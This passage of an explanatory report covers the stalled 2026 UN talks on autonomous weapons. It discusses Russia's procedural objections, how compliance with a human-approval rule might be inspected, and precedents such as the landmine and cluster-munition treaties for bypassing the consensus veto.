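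Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban and a one-year limit on negotiations. It also worries that the talks have focused so heavily on legal compliance that states may neglect the wider moral importance of human control. The coalition would still object to a weapon that complied fully with IHL if it selected which person to kill on its own.

Several states fall between these camps. Singapore said a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that have the most advanced weapons. France was willing to accept a negotiating mandate but also ready to compromise, and Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

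### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. Before the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog post summarising reporting by The Guardian. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots made the same request, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States proposed five years.

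Russia used procedure to slow the conference. On the first day it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, so states had to continue informally. On Thursday it demanded changes to parts of the draft report that did not concern autonomous weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the Americans had sought consensus. The diplomats were unnamed, but earlier CCW meetings had stalled over similar objections.

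The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word.

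Elaborating a text will involve much the same work as negotiating one, but a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have made a binding text the goal. Under the agreed mandate, the experts will develop an instrument within two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, which may include turning it into a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reports. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

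It is unclear exactly which states opposed a treaty. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also describes European and NATO states as supportive of a protocol or open to one. Both descriptions may be partly right, since a government can prefer a non-binding text now and accept a treaty later. Russia's objection was decisive because a single refusal can block agreement.

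Requiring consensus makes agreement difficult even when nearly every government is willing. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, governments influence one another, and many would rather not be the only one to object. But a government willing to object alone can demand changes in return for its agreement, as several did in September.

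The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is true except for a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war. The CCW's most relevant success came in 1995, when its parties banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had not yet used these lasers widely and stood to gain only a modest military advantage from them. They have much more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons, which can keep attacking when the enemy jams their radio links.

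### What inspectors could check

Suppose a treaty required human approval for every strike. An army has two munitions with the same airframe, camera and warhead. One waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks without it. They look identical, and the difference may be a single software setting.

An inspector with access to the software could tell an approved setting from a forbidden one. If 5% of an army's munitions had the forbidden setting, checking 59 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But the army could install the approved setting before the visit and change it back the next day, whereas a landmine destroyed in front of an inspector cannot be restored.

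Armies also have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their software. An enemy who learned how a munition recognises tanks could design better decoys. Türkiye formally stated that the September report should not require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. Inspectors could instead compare a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, with one the state had declared. A match would show that the software had not changed since the declaration, but not that the declared version waited for approval.

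The chair's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a treaty that banned the capability itself would avoid some of these difficulties. Inspectors would not need to know how an army had set its drones on a particular day. But the ban would also cover drones that armies normally use with an operator, so few armies that own them would accept it.

Physical limits are easier to check. An inspector can measure a battery, confirm that a weapon has only a radar receiver, or see that a gun stays on its ship. A treaty could also require states to report accidents, keep records of each attack, and publish how they conduct legal reviews. These duties would make it easier for allies and journalists to ask about a missing report, though they would not stop a determined violator.

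Recovered weapons can also supply evidence. An unencrypted target list like the one investigators found in Zaporizhzhia would be strong evidence of a breach of the ICRC's proposed ban if it included "person". But an army that expected investigators to search its recovered weapons would encrypt the list.

A treaty can be useful without inspections. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies, which had little to gain from these weapons, have largely respected it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union, whose leaders believed the weapons might be valuable, secretly ran a huge programme after joining. Autonomous weapons are useful enough that a treaty without inspections would depend heavily on governments that want to comply for other reasons, such as protecting their own civilians or keeping their allies' trust.

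### Ways around the veto

The CCW offers one way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties and notes that the conference would be open to all states. In September Panama suggested exploring this route. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough if all of them supported the procedure.

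But a majority can only convene the conference. Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and argue that it still had a veto.

States could also adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same once they had a complete text, but their treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

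Governments can also negotiate outside the UN's forums, as they did over landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban within about a year. The negotiating conference in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not insist on exceptions, including one for Korea. The United States withdrew its proposals, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

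Norway used a similar approach for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After the CCW failed to open negotiations on a ban in 2006, Norway started a separate process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China, the three largest military powers, have not joined either treaty.

The landmine ban still had substantial effects. Countries that joined destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. Even the United States largely stopped using them for more than two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But Russia has laid large numbers in Ukraine.

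A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence than the mine ban. By the 1990s, mines were killing or injuring thousands of civilians every year, and photographs of amputees made the harm obvious. Few deaths have been reliably linked to a machine's choice of target. Mines were also an old technology of limited value to many armies, whereas armies are still discovering what autonomous weapons can do. A ban limited to weapons that target people would have the best prospects, because it would resemble the mine ban and leave armies free to use autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles.

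South Africa, India and South Korea want to keep the work in the CCW because they fear that separate forums would produce conflicting rules. Stop Killer Robots thinks the forum matters less than starting negotiations. In March, the chair warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if states could not agree in the CCW, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The threat may be useful even if no country carries it out, since Russia and the United States have more influence over a text in the CCW than over one that other states write without them.

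Any treaty would also have to keep its members when military threats worsen. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine ban because of the danger from Russia. A withdrawal from that ban takes effect after six months, or at the end of the war if the country is already fighting one. A country that has destroyed its mines then needs time to make or buy new ones. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same withdrawal clause, a government that had only disabled its drones' autonomous mode could re-enable that mode on the day its withdrawal took effect.
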